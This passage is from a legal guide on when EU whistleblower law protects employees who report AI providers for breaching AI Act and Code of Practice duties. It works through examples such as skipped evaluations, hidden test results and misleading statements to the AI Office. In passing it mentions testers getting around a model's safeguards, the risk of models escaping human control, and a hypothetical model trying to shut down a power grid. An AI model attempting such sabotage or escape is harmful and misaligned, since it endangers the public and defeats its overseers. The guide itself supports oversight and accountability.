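- The Act's aims conflict. Article 1 also promotes the uptake of AI and supports innovation, so a fast release may serve one aim and damage another. It gives no way to weigh them.
- The Directive exists to improve enforcement. If conduct breaks no rule and evades none, the AI Office has nothing to enforce.
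- Almost any serious concern about AI could be said to frustrate the aim of safety, which would leave the requirement of a breach with little meaning.

The European Commission also takes the narrow view. In its 2024 review, it equates this part of the definition with "cases of abuse of law" and criticises several member states for omitting it, mainly because the omission affects reports about tax. Germany included it, and its statute calls such conduct *missbräuchlich* (abusive).

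The phrase may matter less for the AI Act than for tax law. Tax rules are full of precise conditions that a clever adviser can satisfy on paper, but a duty to "assess" risks is harder to satisfy that way. If a company orders its testers to leave out the one capability it is worried about, a court does not need the concept of abuse to find that the company never properly assessed the risk.

An employee who wrongly believes in the broad reading may still be protected if her belief was reasonable, at least until a court rules on the point. Koivula and Koch write that the Directive covers the "spirit of the law", by which they mean it covers attempts to get around the letter of the law. A worried engineer might take the phrase to mean safety in general, but their guide supports the narrow reading. A court would also hesitate to accept such a mistake, because it could bring almost any safety concern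 under the Directive.

### One report in three versions

An engineer works on a team that tests whether her company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is a model with systemic risk, and the company sells it in the EU or is about to. This example assumes that the duty to assess systemic risks includes this risk, and that she reports to an authority in the correct way.

In the first version, the company released the model in September. According to the company's records, her team completed the tests, but she knows that it never ran them. The Directive protects her. She has first-hand knowledge of an omission that already happened, and the false record suggests an attempt to hide it. If an outside laboratory actually ran the tests and someone recorded the wrong team, she has made an honest mistake and keeps her protection, unless she could easily have found this out.

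In the second version, the release is three weeks away and the tests take five. The head of product has written to the team that the date is fixed and that they can finish testing afterwards. No breach has occurred yet, but a release without the tests is very likely, because the person in charge has made the decision and there isn't enough time to finish them. She can reasonably believe that this would be a breach, even if the company argues that testing later is enough, because under recital 114 of the AI Act providers should evaluate these models, in particular before they first reach the market. She should therefore be protected, and she remains protected if the company reads her report and postpones the release. Her case would be much weaker if the head of product had only wondered aloud whether the tests were worth the delay. It would also be weaker in a country whose law didn't cover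 future breaches. She could wait there until the release to report, but by then the public would already have the model.

In the third version, the team ran every test it had planned and the model passed. She thinks that current tests cannot show what a skilled attacker could do with such a model, and that the company should not release it. The Directive probably does not protect this report, because she has not identified anything the company failed to do, and the company has not set up an artificial arrangement to escape a duty. This is so even if her information is true and many experts agree with her.

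Her best argument would be that a test that cannot detect a danger does not assess it. This becomes persuasive if she can add a fact, such as that managers rejected a better test because they expected the model to fail it. She then has a reasonable suspicion that the company did not properly assess the risk, and her report should qualify.

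## Which duties on general-purpose AI models can a report concern?

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Article 55 contains most of the safety duties and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. An employee therefore needs to know whether her company's model has systemic risk before she can say which duties the company has breached.

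### Duties on every model

**Technical documentation.** Article 53, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to write technical documentation for the model and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider hands it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks, so until then the provider's staff may be the only people who know that the documentation is missing or out of date.

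Suppose a company released a model in April and asks an engineer in September to write the documentation because the AI Office has just requested it. The company had a duty to have the documentation ready, so it was probably in breach all summer, and the document's version history would show this. Documentation that reports only the evaluations that went well would also be a breach. The evidence would be a result in the company's internal records that the documentation leaves out.

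**Information for downstream providers.** A model's provider must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. If internal tests show that a model often gets drug doses wrong in Polish, but the customer documentation claims equal performance in all EU languages, an employee who has both documents has strong evidence. An engineer at a hospital software firm who discovers the problem can report it too, because the Directive also covers breaches at organisations that a person deals with through work. A complaint only that the documentation lacks detail would be weaker, since Article 53 lets providers protect their trade secrets.

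**Copyright policy.** Providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular with opt-outs, by which rights holders forbid the automated copying of their work for data mining. A company might have a well-written policy but set its web crawler to ignore opt-outs. Since Article 53 requires a policy "to identify and comply with" opt-outs, a policy that nobody follows is unlikely to be enough. The crawler's settings would be good evidence, and an employee who reported this would not need to prove that the company copied any particular book unlawfully. Copyright is not one of the Directive's ten areas, so this duty extends the Directive to some complaints that it probably did not cover before.

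**Training summary.** The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template. Anyone can see whether a summary exists, but an employee may also know whether it is accurate. If she has seen the list of training datasets and knows that the summary omits a huge collection of pirated books, she can report the omission. A small omission may not be a breach, because recital 107 of the Act describes a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed, such as one that lists the main collections.

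**Authorised representative.** Article 54 requires providers established outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. This affects most frontier companies, which are American. The law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists this duty. The representative acts under a written mandate, checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking its duties, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

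The obvious breach is failing to appoint a representative. A provider might also appoint one but refuse to send it the documentation, which the representative's staff could report. They could also report their own employer if it knows that the provider is breaking the rules but keeps representing it for the fee.

### What open-source developers do not have to do

Providers of open-source models do not have to appoint a representative or meet the first two duties in Article 53, which cover technical documentation and information for downstream providers. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training.

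The open-source exemption applies only if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. A company that publishes the weights but forbids commercial use probably does not qualify, so an employee there could report missing documentation even if the company calls its model open source.

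Models with systemic risk do not get the exemption. A developer that has always published its weights and written little documentation would need the full set once it trained a large enough model.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

A general-purpose AI model can be classed as having systemic risk through the presumption that applies above 10^25 training operations or by a Commission decision. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can decide on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to a European Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated.

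Engineers commonly estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data) and then by six. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is 63% of the threshold, but recital 111 also counts other work meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If the company spent 2 × 10^24 operations on generating synthetic training data and 2.5 × 10^24 on further training, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. If it left out this work, it would wrongly conclude that the presumption does not apply.

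An infrastructure engineer who has never seen the parameter count can estimate the same figure from the hardware. Suppose the company used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and kept them 40% busy on average. Together they performed 4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, they would have reached 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the run lasted three months, the company can hardly claim that the run stayed below the threshold.

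Both methods are rough, so an employee whose estimate comes out at 1.02 × 10^25 should explain how she got it and not insist that the company is over the threshold. She should also check the current threshold, since the European Commission describes it as under review.

### Failing to notify

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The second trigger can come long before training ends. For example, if the board approves a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 1 March, the company should notify the Commission by 15 March.

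An employee may know about the training run but not whether her company notified the Commission. Approval of the run proves little by itself, but a message from the legal team telling people to keep quiet about the run's size until after launch would support a reasonable suspicion that the company had failed to notify the Commission. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. The model's absence from that list is a clue, but the list may be out of date, or the Commission may have accepted an argument that the model is safe enough to stay out of that category.

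An employee can report a provider for misleading the Commission, for example if the provider says that its model is poor at biology and the employee has seen a test result from the previous week that shows the opposite.

A company that does not notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities must still comply with Article 55, because the model counts as one with systemic risk whether or not the Commission knows about it. An employee who discovers an unnotified model may therefore find that the company also skipped the evaluation and the risk assessment, and she can report all three failures.

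### Evaluation and adversarial testing

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous, and providers must document that testing.

Skipping the tests altogether is the clearest breach, but an employee is more likely to come across something in between:

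- The company tests one version of the model, trains it further, and releases the more capable version without testing it again. The version numbers in the test logs and the release record would not match.
- The testers find a reliable way around the model's safeguards, and a manager asks them to leave it out of the written results. The evidence would be the manager's message and the testers' notes.
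- The company's own protocol gives outside testers two weeks, and they get two days. A calendar and a contract are enough to show this.

An employee who thinks her company's tests are too easy can point to the words "state of the art". If every recent model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. A company that still relies on it may be in breach, even if its testing has not changed since last year. Her case is strongest if a better test exists and other companies use it.

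For some risks, no good test exists. Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model might escape its developers' control, so it is hard to identify a standard protocol that a company failed to follow. An employee could still report that the company did not test for this risk at all. If the company tried a reasonable method and the employee prefers another, that is probably a scientific disagreement rather than a breach.

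The testing must also aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a company does not infringe Article 55 by failing to test for abilities unrelated to those risks, such as long division.

### Assessing and mitigating systemic risk

For people with safety concerns, Article 55(1)(b) contains the broadest duty in the Act. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

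Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of these risks includes cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation that harms people, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The engineer in the earlier example, who worried that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, was therefore dealing with a risk that the Commission expects her company to address. A chatbot that insults one bank's customers does not pose a risk at Union level.

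A company can breach this duty by failing to assess the risk properly, or by assessing it well and then failing to act on it. An employee might know there was no proper assessment because the risk report is dated before the test results it supposedly discusses.

The second kind of failure often leaves better evidence. Suppose the provider concludes in its assessment that the model is safe to release because a filter blocks questions about making pathogens. Large customers complain that the filter slows the model down, so the sales team has it switched off for them. The employee can point to the page of the assessment that relies on the filter and to the setting that shows it is off. She does not need expertise in biology to see that the two conflict.

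An assessment can also leave out a way people use the model. The Commission's FAQ says that the rules on models apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and that the provider's risk management should consider such use. An employee can report that a company sells its model as an agent but has assessed it only as a chatbot.

Reports that challenge a company's final decision to accept a risk are harder to support, because the Act sets no maximum level of risk and leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice. If the company assessed a danger carefully, took measures against it and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, an employee who thinks that risk is far too high cannot point to a limit that the company exceeded. Her best option is to look for a weakness in the measures, such as a safeguard that the company's own testers got around in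 an afternoon.

### Serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible measures to correct them. The definition is in Article 3(49), which AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the 2024 text in a database of AI laws, reproduces. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

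- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a hospital uses software that runs on the company's model, and the software gives a wrong dose that kills a patient. The hospital writes to the company's support desk. A support worker passes the message to her manager, who closes the ticket because the hospital "should have checked". If nobody has told the AI Office six weeks later, the support worker can report this, and the ticket shows when the company found out. A delay of two or three days would be much harder to call a breach, because the Act sets no deadline in days for model providers, although the Code of Practice suggests some.

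The third item on the list is broader than it looks because it is the only one that doesn't require a death or something "serious". Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a malfunction that shows users' private conversations to strangers could count as a serious incident as well as a breach of data protection law.

This definition does not cover near misses. A model that tries and fails to shut down a power grid has not disrupted it. The attempt might still show that the company failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risks, and an employee would do better to report it under that duty.

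The duty to "keep track" applies even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A provider is probably not keeping track of incidents if it gives its customers no way to tell it about them, or deletes their messages after a week.

### Security of the model and the buildings it runs in

The security engineer from the first section, who found that too many accounts could access the model's weights, would rely on Article 55(1)(d). It requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure", so a report could also concern an unlocked server room or visitors whose identity nobody checks. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model among the risks to consider.

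Because the word "adequate" is vague, the best evidence is often someone else's judgement that the company has already seen. Suppose the company hired an outside firm to test its defences, and in May the firm found that contractors could copy the model's weights to a portable drive and rated this as critical. If contractors can still do this in October, the employee does not have to argue about what "adequate" means. They can report that the company has known about a critical flaw for five months and has not fixed it.

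Many providers rent their data centres, but the duty still belongs to the provider. A technician at the data centre who sees the problem through her work can also report it.

It is unclear whether the theft of a model's weights is a serious incident. The weights are valuable property, but the company still has its own copy, and the Act does not specify whether such a theft counts as serious harm. A whistleblower can avoid the question by reporting the poor security that allowed the theft.

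### Telling the AI Office the truth

Breaches involving what a company tells the regulator are among the easiest to prove. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, which can request documents and information under Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model for an evaluation, failing to carry out measures it has requested, or infringing the duties described above.

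An engineer might compile 40 test results for her company's reply to the AI Office, and the company might then leave out the two worst. She would still have the original spreadsheet and would know that the reply was incomplete, even if she did not know whether the results amounted to a systemic risk.

It is less clear what happens when the company volunteers the information. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to check compliance through informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Much of what the AI Office learns will therefore come from meetings and presentations, without a request under Article 91.

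An employee can argue that a misleading slide in such a meeting is an infringement even if nobody requested the information, because Article 101 lists failing to comply with a request "or" supplying misleading information. The company would reply that both belong to the same point about requests under Article 91. It could add that the AI Omnibus's new rules on AI systems expressly require even a voluntary reply to be correct, while the rules on models have no such provision. The employee's reading seems reasonable enough to protect her, but she should not rely on it alone. If the slide hid a failed safety test, she should also say which duty the failed test relates to.

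The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine larger than its turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

None of this affects whether the reporter qualifies for protection. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, but an employee can also report infringements that were neither.

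### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page. If a company released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025, and neither has any technical documentation, an employee who reports this today is reporting a breach only for the September model.

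She might be able to report the June model before the deadline, because the Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur". In October 2026 the company still has ten months to write the documentation, so it would be difficult to show that a breach is very likely. It would be much easier in July 2027 if nobody had started, or at any time if a manager had written that the company did not intend to write the documentation.

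This transition matters less at frontier companies than elsewhere, because a model released before August 2025 is now at least 14 months old and these companies focus mostly on newer ones. But companies often keep training an old model and release the result under a new name. The Commission's guidelines generally treat further training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a company could argue that a version released in 2026 still has until August 2027 to comply. An employee should therefore find out when the company first trained and released the underlying model, rather than rely on its name.

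### Rules with later start dates

Article 87 covers every infringement of the AI Act, so a report can also concern the rules on AI systems. The dates vary a good deal:

| Rule | Applies from | Products already on the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First eight prohibited practices | February 2025 | No exception |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No exception |
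| Telling people that they are talking to a machine, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No exception |
| Machine-readable marks in generated content | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Covered only after significant design changes, with a separate deadline for public authorities |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Same |

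The deadline for marking AI-generated pictures depends on when the image generator was released. A generator released in September 2026 already infringes the Act if its pictures are unmarked, but one released in July has until December to comply.

If a general image generator can produce intimate images of the kind the ban covers, its provider infringes the ban only if this output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the safeguards are inadequate. The ban applies from December, so an employee who knows in October that the filters do not work cannot yet report an infringement. But if the company has decided not to repair them before December, a breach is very likely, and she can already report it.

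The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to recital 40 of the AI Omnibus. Under the original timetable, the rules for uses such as recruitment would have started on 2 August 2026, the day the Directive began to cover the Act. A company might sell software for sorting job applications and never have checked its training data for bias. If the date had not moved, an employee could have reported this as a breach of the high-risk rules this autumn. The company now has no duty to make this check until December 2027, so there is no breach of that duty to report yet.

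The danger to job applicants is the same under either timetable. A report might still qualify if the software also breaks data protection law, which the Directive already covers. The employee could also argue that a breach in December 2027 is very likely, but the company can easily reply that it will fix the problem in the remaining 14 months.

An employee who is honestly mistaken about the date may still be protected. A version of the Commission's FAQ from before the Omnibus gives August 2026 for these rules, and an employee who relied on it could argue that she had reasonable grounds for her belief. That argument will be less convincing if her company has since told its staff about the new date.

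For some products the delay may be permanent. The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a system counts as already on the market if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market in time. A company that starts selling its recruitment software in November 2027 and does not change the design may never have to meet these rules, so its employees may never be able to report it for breaking them.

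## Is departing from the Code of Practice a reportable breach?

Departing from the Code of Practice is not by itself a reportable breach, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to infringements of the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. An employee who reports only that her company ignored one of the Code's measures has not yet described a breach. But the Code is far more detailed than Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk, so a departure from the Code is often the best evidence she will have that her company infringed Article 55.

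### The Code's legal status

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance.

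Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow a provider to rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate that it complies with the duties in those articles, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

Under the Code's own objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code. The Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards. Employees can report an infringement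 of the Act even if their company follows every measure in the Code. A company can also depart from a measure and comply with the Act in some other way.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament thought the final Code narrowed the Act, while an industry association thought it went beyond the Act. A company that ignores a particular measure may not have infringed anything if the association is right about that measure. If the members of parliament are right, even following the measure may not be enough to comply with the Act.

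The Commission also promised signatories a grace period. According to *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, the AI Office would treat signatories that fell short during this period as acting in good faith, and would help rather than penalise them. The grace period affects fines, but not what the Act requires or whether an employee who reports an omission is protected.

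### Who has signed

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Code's Safety and Security chapter does not yet apply to them. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

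xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For safety concerns, its staff are therefore in the same position as staff at OpenAI, but xAI has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and CSET noted in July 2025 that it had announced it would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

### A skipped evaluation at a signatory

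Every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risks. Suppose one company's Framework requires it to spend two weeks before each release testing whether the model can break into a simulated corporate network without human help. In September the company releases a model without running the test, because the testers were busy with another product. An engineer knows the test was skipped because she manages the test network and nobody used it.

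Measure 1.1 of the Code required the company to write the Framework. Measure 1.2 requires it to implement "the processes and measures outlined in their Framework". By skipping the test, the company departed from both its Framework and the Code. It cannot argue that cyberattacks were irrelevant to its model, because they are one of four risks that every signatory must examine.

Under Commitment 4, the company must also use its evaluation results to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, and it may release the model only if it decides they are. Here it made that decision without a result it had considered necessary.

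So far, the engineer has shown only that the company broke a voluntary commitment. To show a breach of the Act, she relies on Article 55(1)(a), which requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and Article 55(1)(b), which requires the company to assess systemic risks. She argues that the company's own experts chose this test as the way to assess the risk of cyberattacks, and that the company released the model without running the test or replacing it. If that is right, the company did not evaluate the model for one of its main risks, and this infringes Article 55 whatever the Code requires.

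The company has several possible replies:

- **It ran a different test.** The Code accepts other methods that achieve equal or better safety. If the substitute was as good, the company has probably complied with Article 55, even though it ignored its own Framework.
- **It relied on old results.** Measure 1.2 does not require a company to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This is a good answer if the new model is barely different from the last one, and a poor one if it is much better at writing code.
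- **Its Framework was stricter than the law.** A company that promises five cyber tests and runs four may well satisfy Article 55.
- **It had changed the Framework.** Measure 1.3 requires a dated changelog that explains each update, so the engineer can check whether the change came before the release.

She does not have to rule out all of these before she reports. Article 6 of the Directive requires reasonable grounds, and she has them if the Framework requires the test, she knows that nobody ran it, and she knows of nothing that replaced it. Her report should name Article 55 and explain why the missing test means that the company did not properly evaluate the model, rather than say only that the company "violated its Framework".

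Signatories run quicker checks during training, at trigger points that their Frameworks must set, such as a certain amount of computing power. Her case would be weaker if the company had skipped one of these, because it could argue that the full assessment before release made up for it.

The company's own account of the omission may also be evidence. At least once a year after a release, a signatory has to assess its Framework and record any failures to follow it, with the reasons. If the company recorded the missed test and planned a remedy, it can more easily claim that it takes the duty seriously. If a manager had the entry removed, the engineer may be able to report an attempt to conceal a breach. The AI Office may not notice on its own, because Measure 1.4 requires companies to send it the Framework and any updates, but not these yearly assessments.

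### The same omission at a company that has not signed

Article 55 applies in full to companies that have not signed the Code, but the Code's measures do not. If the company in the example had not signed, the engineer could not argue that it departed from the Code, and the company might not have a Framework in the Code's sense. But many AI companies have published their own safety frameworks, and these can still be evidence.

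The strength of the evidence depends on what the company told the Commission. If it presented its safety framework as its "alternative adequate means" of compliance, then skipping the test undermines the method it chose, and her case is about as strong as it would be if the company had signed the Code. If it relied on something else, the framework is only an internal policy, though it would still show what the company's experts thought the model needed.

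The whistleblower probably does not know what the company sent to the Commission. She can describe what the framework requires and what happened, and the AI Office can compare her account with its own files. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so the files on a non-signatory may contain a fairly specific promise.

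The Code can also serve as a benchmark. CSET expects it to indicate how much rigour the regulator wants from companies that comply in other ways. If most leading developers run a certain kind of cyber test under the Code, a non-signatory will find it harder to argue that a "state of the art" evaluation doesn't need one. But the Act allows companies to use other methods, so a non-signatory's departure from the Code is by itself weak evidence of a breach.

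Under Article 55(2), companies that do not adhere to the Code "shall demonstrate" other adequate means of compliance. If an employee knows that her company has prepared nothing, and that its lawyers have decided to wait and see whether anyone asks, she could report an infringement of Article 55(2) itself. The company would reply that the article sets no deadline. Her reading is reasonable, but a missing evaluation would be a safer basis for the report.

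### Limits that a company sets for itself

The AI Act sets no maximum level of risk, but a signatory to the Code must set its own limits. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable levels of risk based on what its model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses these levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin.

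For example, a Framework might require the company to add strong safeguards once a model helps untrained people complete more than 30% of a test procedure that stands in for making a pathogen. If the model scores 34% and the company releases it without the safeguards, an employee who has the test result and the Framework can show the problem by comparing the score with the threshold. A score of 29% would be less clear, but she could argue that the company left no real margin, particularly if the testers had little time to find out what the model could do.

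Nothing in the Code stops a company from raising its risk limit from 30% to 40% the week before a release, as long as it can justify the change, records it in the changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET is therefore slightly optimistic in saying that fixing limits in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. An employee may know the real reason for the change. If the changelog cites "improved methodology" but the head of research wrote that the model would never pass at 30%, the employee has good grounds to suspect that the company did not properly assess the risk.

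If the company had set the limit at 90% from the start, she would have a much weaker case. Because the company chose its own limit, she would have to show that its justification made no sense.

### Model Reports

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

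An employee can check many of these statements against the company's records. Suppose she watched a colleague read through 200 outputs and pick the five most harmless for the company's report. She can tell that the samples were not random without knowing how dangerous the model is. Her own report should also explain what the samples hid and which duty in Article 55 that concerns.

Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so the public usually sees much less than the full documents. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny. An employee who compares the full report with what happened is therefore nearly always giving the authorities new information, which the Directive requires.

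Some departures from the Code are too small to matter. A company normally sends the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release, but the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. A company that sends the full report after 18 business days has missed the Code's deadline, but the Act contains no such deadline, and an employee would struggle to explain how a delay of three business days infringed Article 55.

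### Resources for the people responsible

Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management must make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Article 55 does not mention resources, so a small safety budget does not by itself infringe the Act.

A shortage of computing power can explain why an infringement happened. If testers ask for 1,000 chips for two weeks and get 100, they may finish only a tenth of the planned runs. If the company then describes the testing as complete, the request and the reply are strong evidence that the evaluation was inadequate. If the shortage didn't affect the testing, the complaint is probably about a badly run team, which the Directive does not clearly cover.

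Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for what, is easier to check. A large company can satisfy it by meeting a list of conditions, including that the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. A company whose head of product is also its chief risk officer cannot satisfy the measure this way, though it may do so in another.

### What does Measure 8.3 promise to whistleblowers?

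Measure 8.3 requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach". It lists seven example signs of such a culture, including leaders who explain the Framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use.

The last two examples concern whistleblowers directly. One is reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and making the policy easy to find, for instance on the company's website. The other is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through their work for the company, if they have "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity".

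This second example covers information about risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law. An earlier section described an engineer who distrusted her team's biology tests, although the team had run all of them. She has no breach to report, but she does have information about a systemic risk and reasonable grounds to believe it, so a company with the culture Measure 8.3 describes would not punish her for giving it to the AI Office. She would not need to decide whether a law covered her report.

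In other ways the example is narrower than the Directive. It mentions only systemic risks, so it does not cover a report about copyright. It also does not cover reports made inside the company, which the Directive protects. Whether it covers disclosures to the press is unclear, because it refers to a person "publishing or providing information" and then to "competent authorities". "Publishing" could include giving the story to a newspaper, or the reference to authorities could limit both "publishing" and "providing". The first reading gives "publishing" its normal meaning, but a company would certainly argue for the second.

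The main weakness is that all of this is only an example of an indicator of a healthy risk culture. The examples are joined by "and/or", so a company could argue that its risk culture is healthy because it does well on the other six. Signatories make a firmer commitment to outside testers than to their own safety staff. Under Measure 3.5 of the same chapter, they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who test their released models and publish the findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules.

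An employee whose company dismissed her for reporting a danger that broke no law could not rely on Measure 8.3 in court as she could on the Directive. She is not a party to the Code, and it has no rule that makes the employer prove why it dismissed her. If the company copied the measure's promise into its staff policy, national employment or contract law might make it binding, depending on the country. She could also tell the AI Office, which would have good reason to ask the company how the dismissal is consistent with the measure.

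### How the promise became an example

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) included a separate commitment on whistleblowing. Signatories with more than 50 employees would have committed to reporting channels and protection in line with the Directive, and the draft repeated the Directive's main duties, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. It also suggested indicators of success, including anonymous channels specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk. Because the commitment followed the Directive, protection depended on the report being about a breach.

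The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced the second draft's whistleblower provision with a promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or a national authority information about systemic risks. The drafters explained that some stakeholders feared legal confusion if the Code's summary differed from the Directive. Their concern was reasonable, because the second draft applied to companies with "more than 50" employees, while the Directive's duty to have a reporting channel starts at 50.

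The drafters also wanted to help staff at smaller companies, which they believed the Directive did not cover. They were only partly right, because the 50-worker threshold applies only to internal reporting channels. But this belief led them to base the new promise on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b). That seems to be how the wording changed from breaches to risks.

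| Version | Form | What the protected information is about | Who is protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Separate commitment | Breaches, as in the Directive | People the Directive covers |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Separate commitment | Systemic risks | Any worker |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Example under Measure 8.3 | Systemic risks | Any person who learned the information through work for the company |

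The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, commented that the whistleblower protections in the third draft had been "seemingly stripped back". The protections did lose detail, because the duties on channels and deadlines moved to possible wording for a recital. But unlike the second draft, the third protected people who reported dangers that broke no law, and it did so in a full commitment. Those people lost more in the final version.

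The final Code improved some of the wording. "Any worker" became "any person", and the text now names several kinds of retaliation, including legal action and negative evaluations. But the third draft had a yearly reminder about any AI Office mailbox for such information, and the final version replaced it with a reminder of the company's own policy, which is less useful to someone who does not trust the company. A recital confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect anyone's rights under the Directive.

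The third draft may still support an employee's legal argument. It derived a ban on retaliation from Article 55(1)(b), presumably because a company that punishes people for reporting risks will hear about fewer of them. An employee who knows that her company has dismissed several people for reporting risks could report the pattern as evidence that the company does not properly assess systemic risks. This argument is untested and would be weak if it rested on a single dismissal.

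### What do companies' own policies show?

A published whistleblowing policy lets staff see, before they report anything, whether their company accepts concerns about risk or only reports of illegal conduct. It also lets outsiders compare the policy with what the company does. When the Future of Life Institute assessed seven developers for its AI Safety Index in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy. Other companies may have done so since.

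For the index, the institute collects public information, sends companies a survey and asks a panel of independent experts to grade the results. It looks at whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is and how the company has treated people who spoke up. In its late 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute compared the public record of eight companies with the examples in Measure 8.3:

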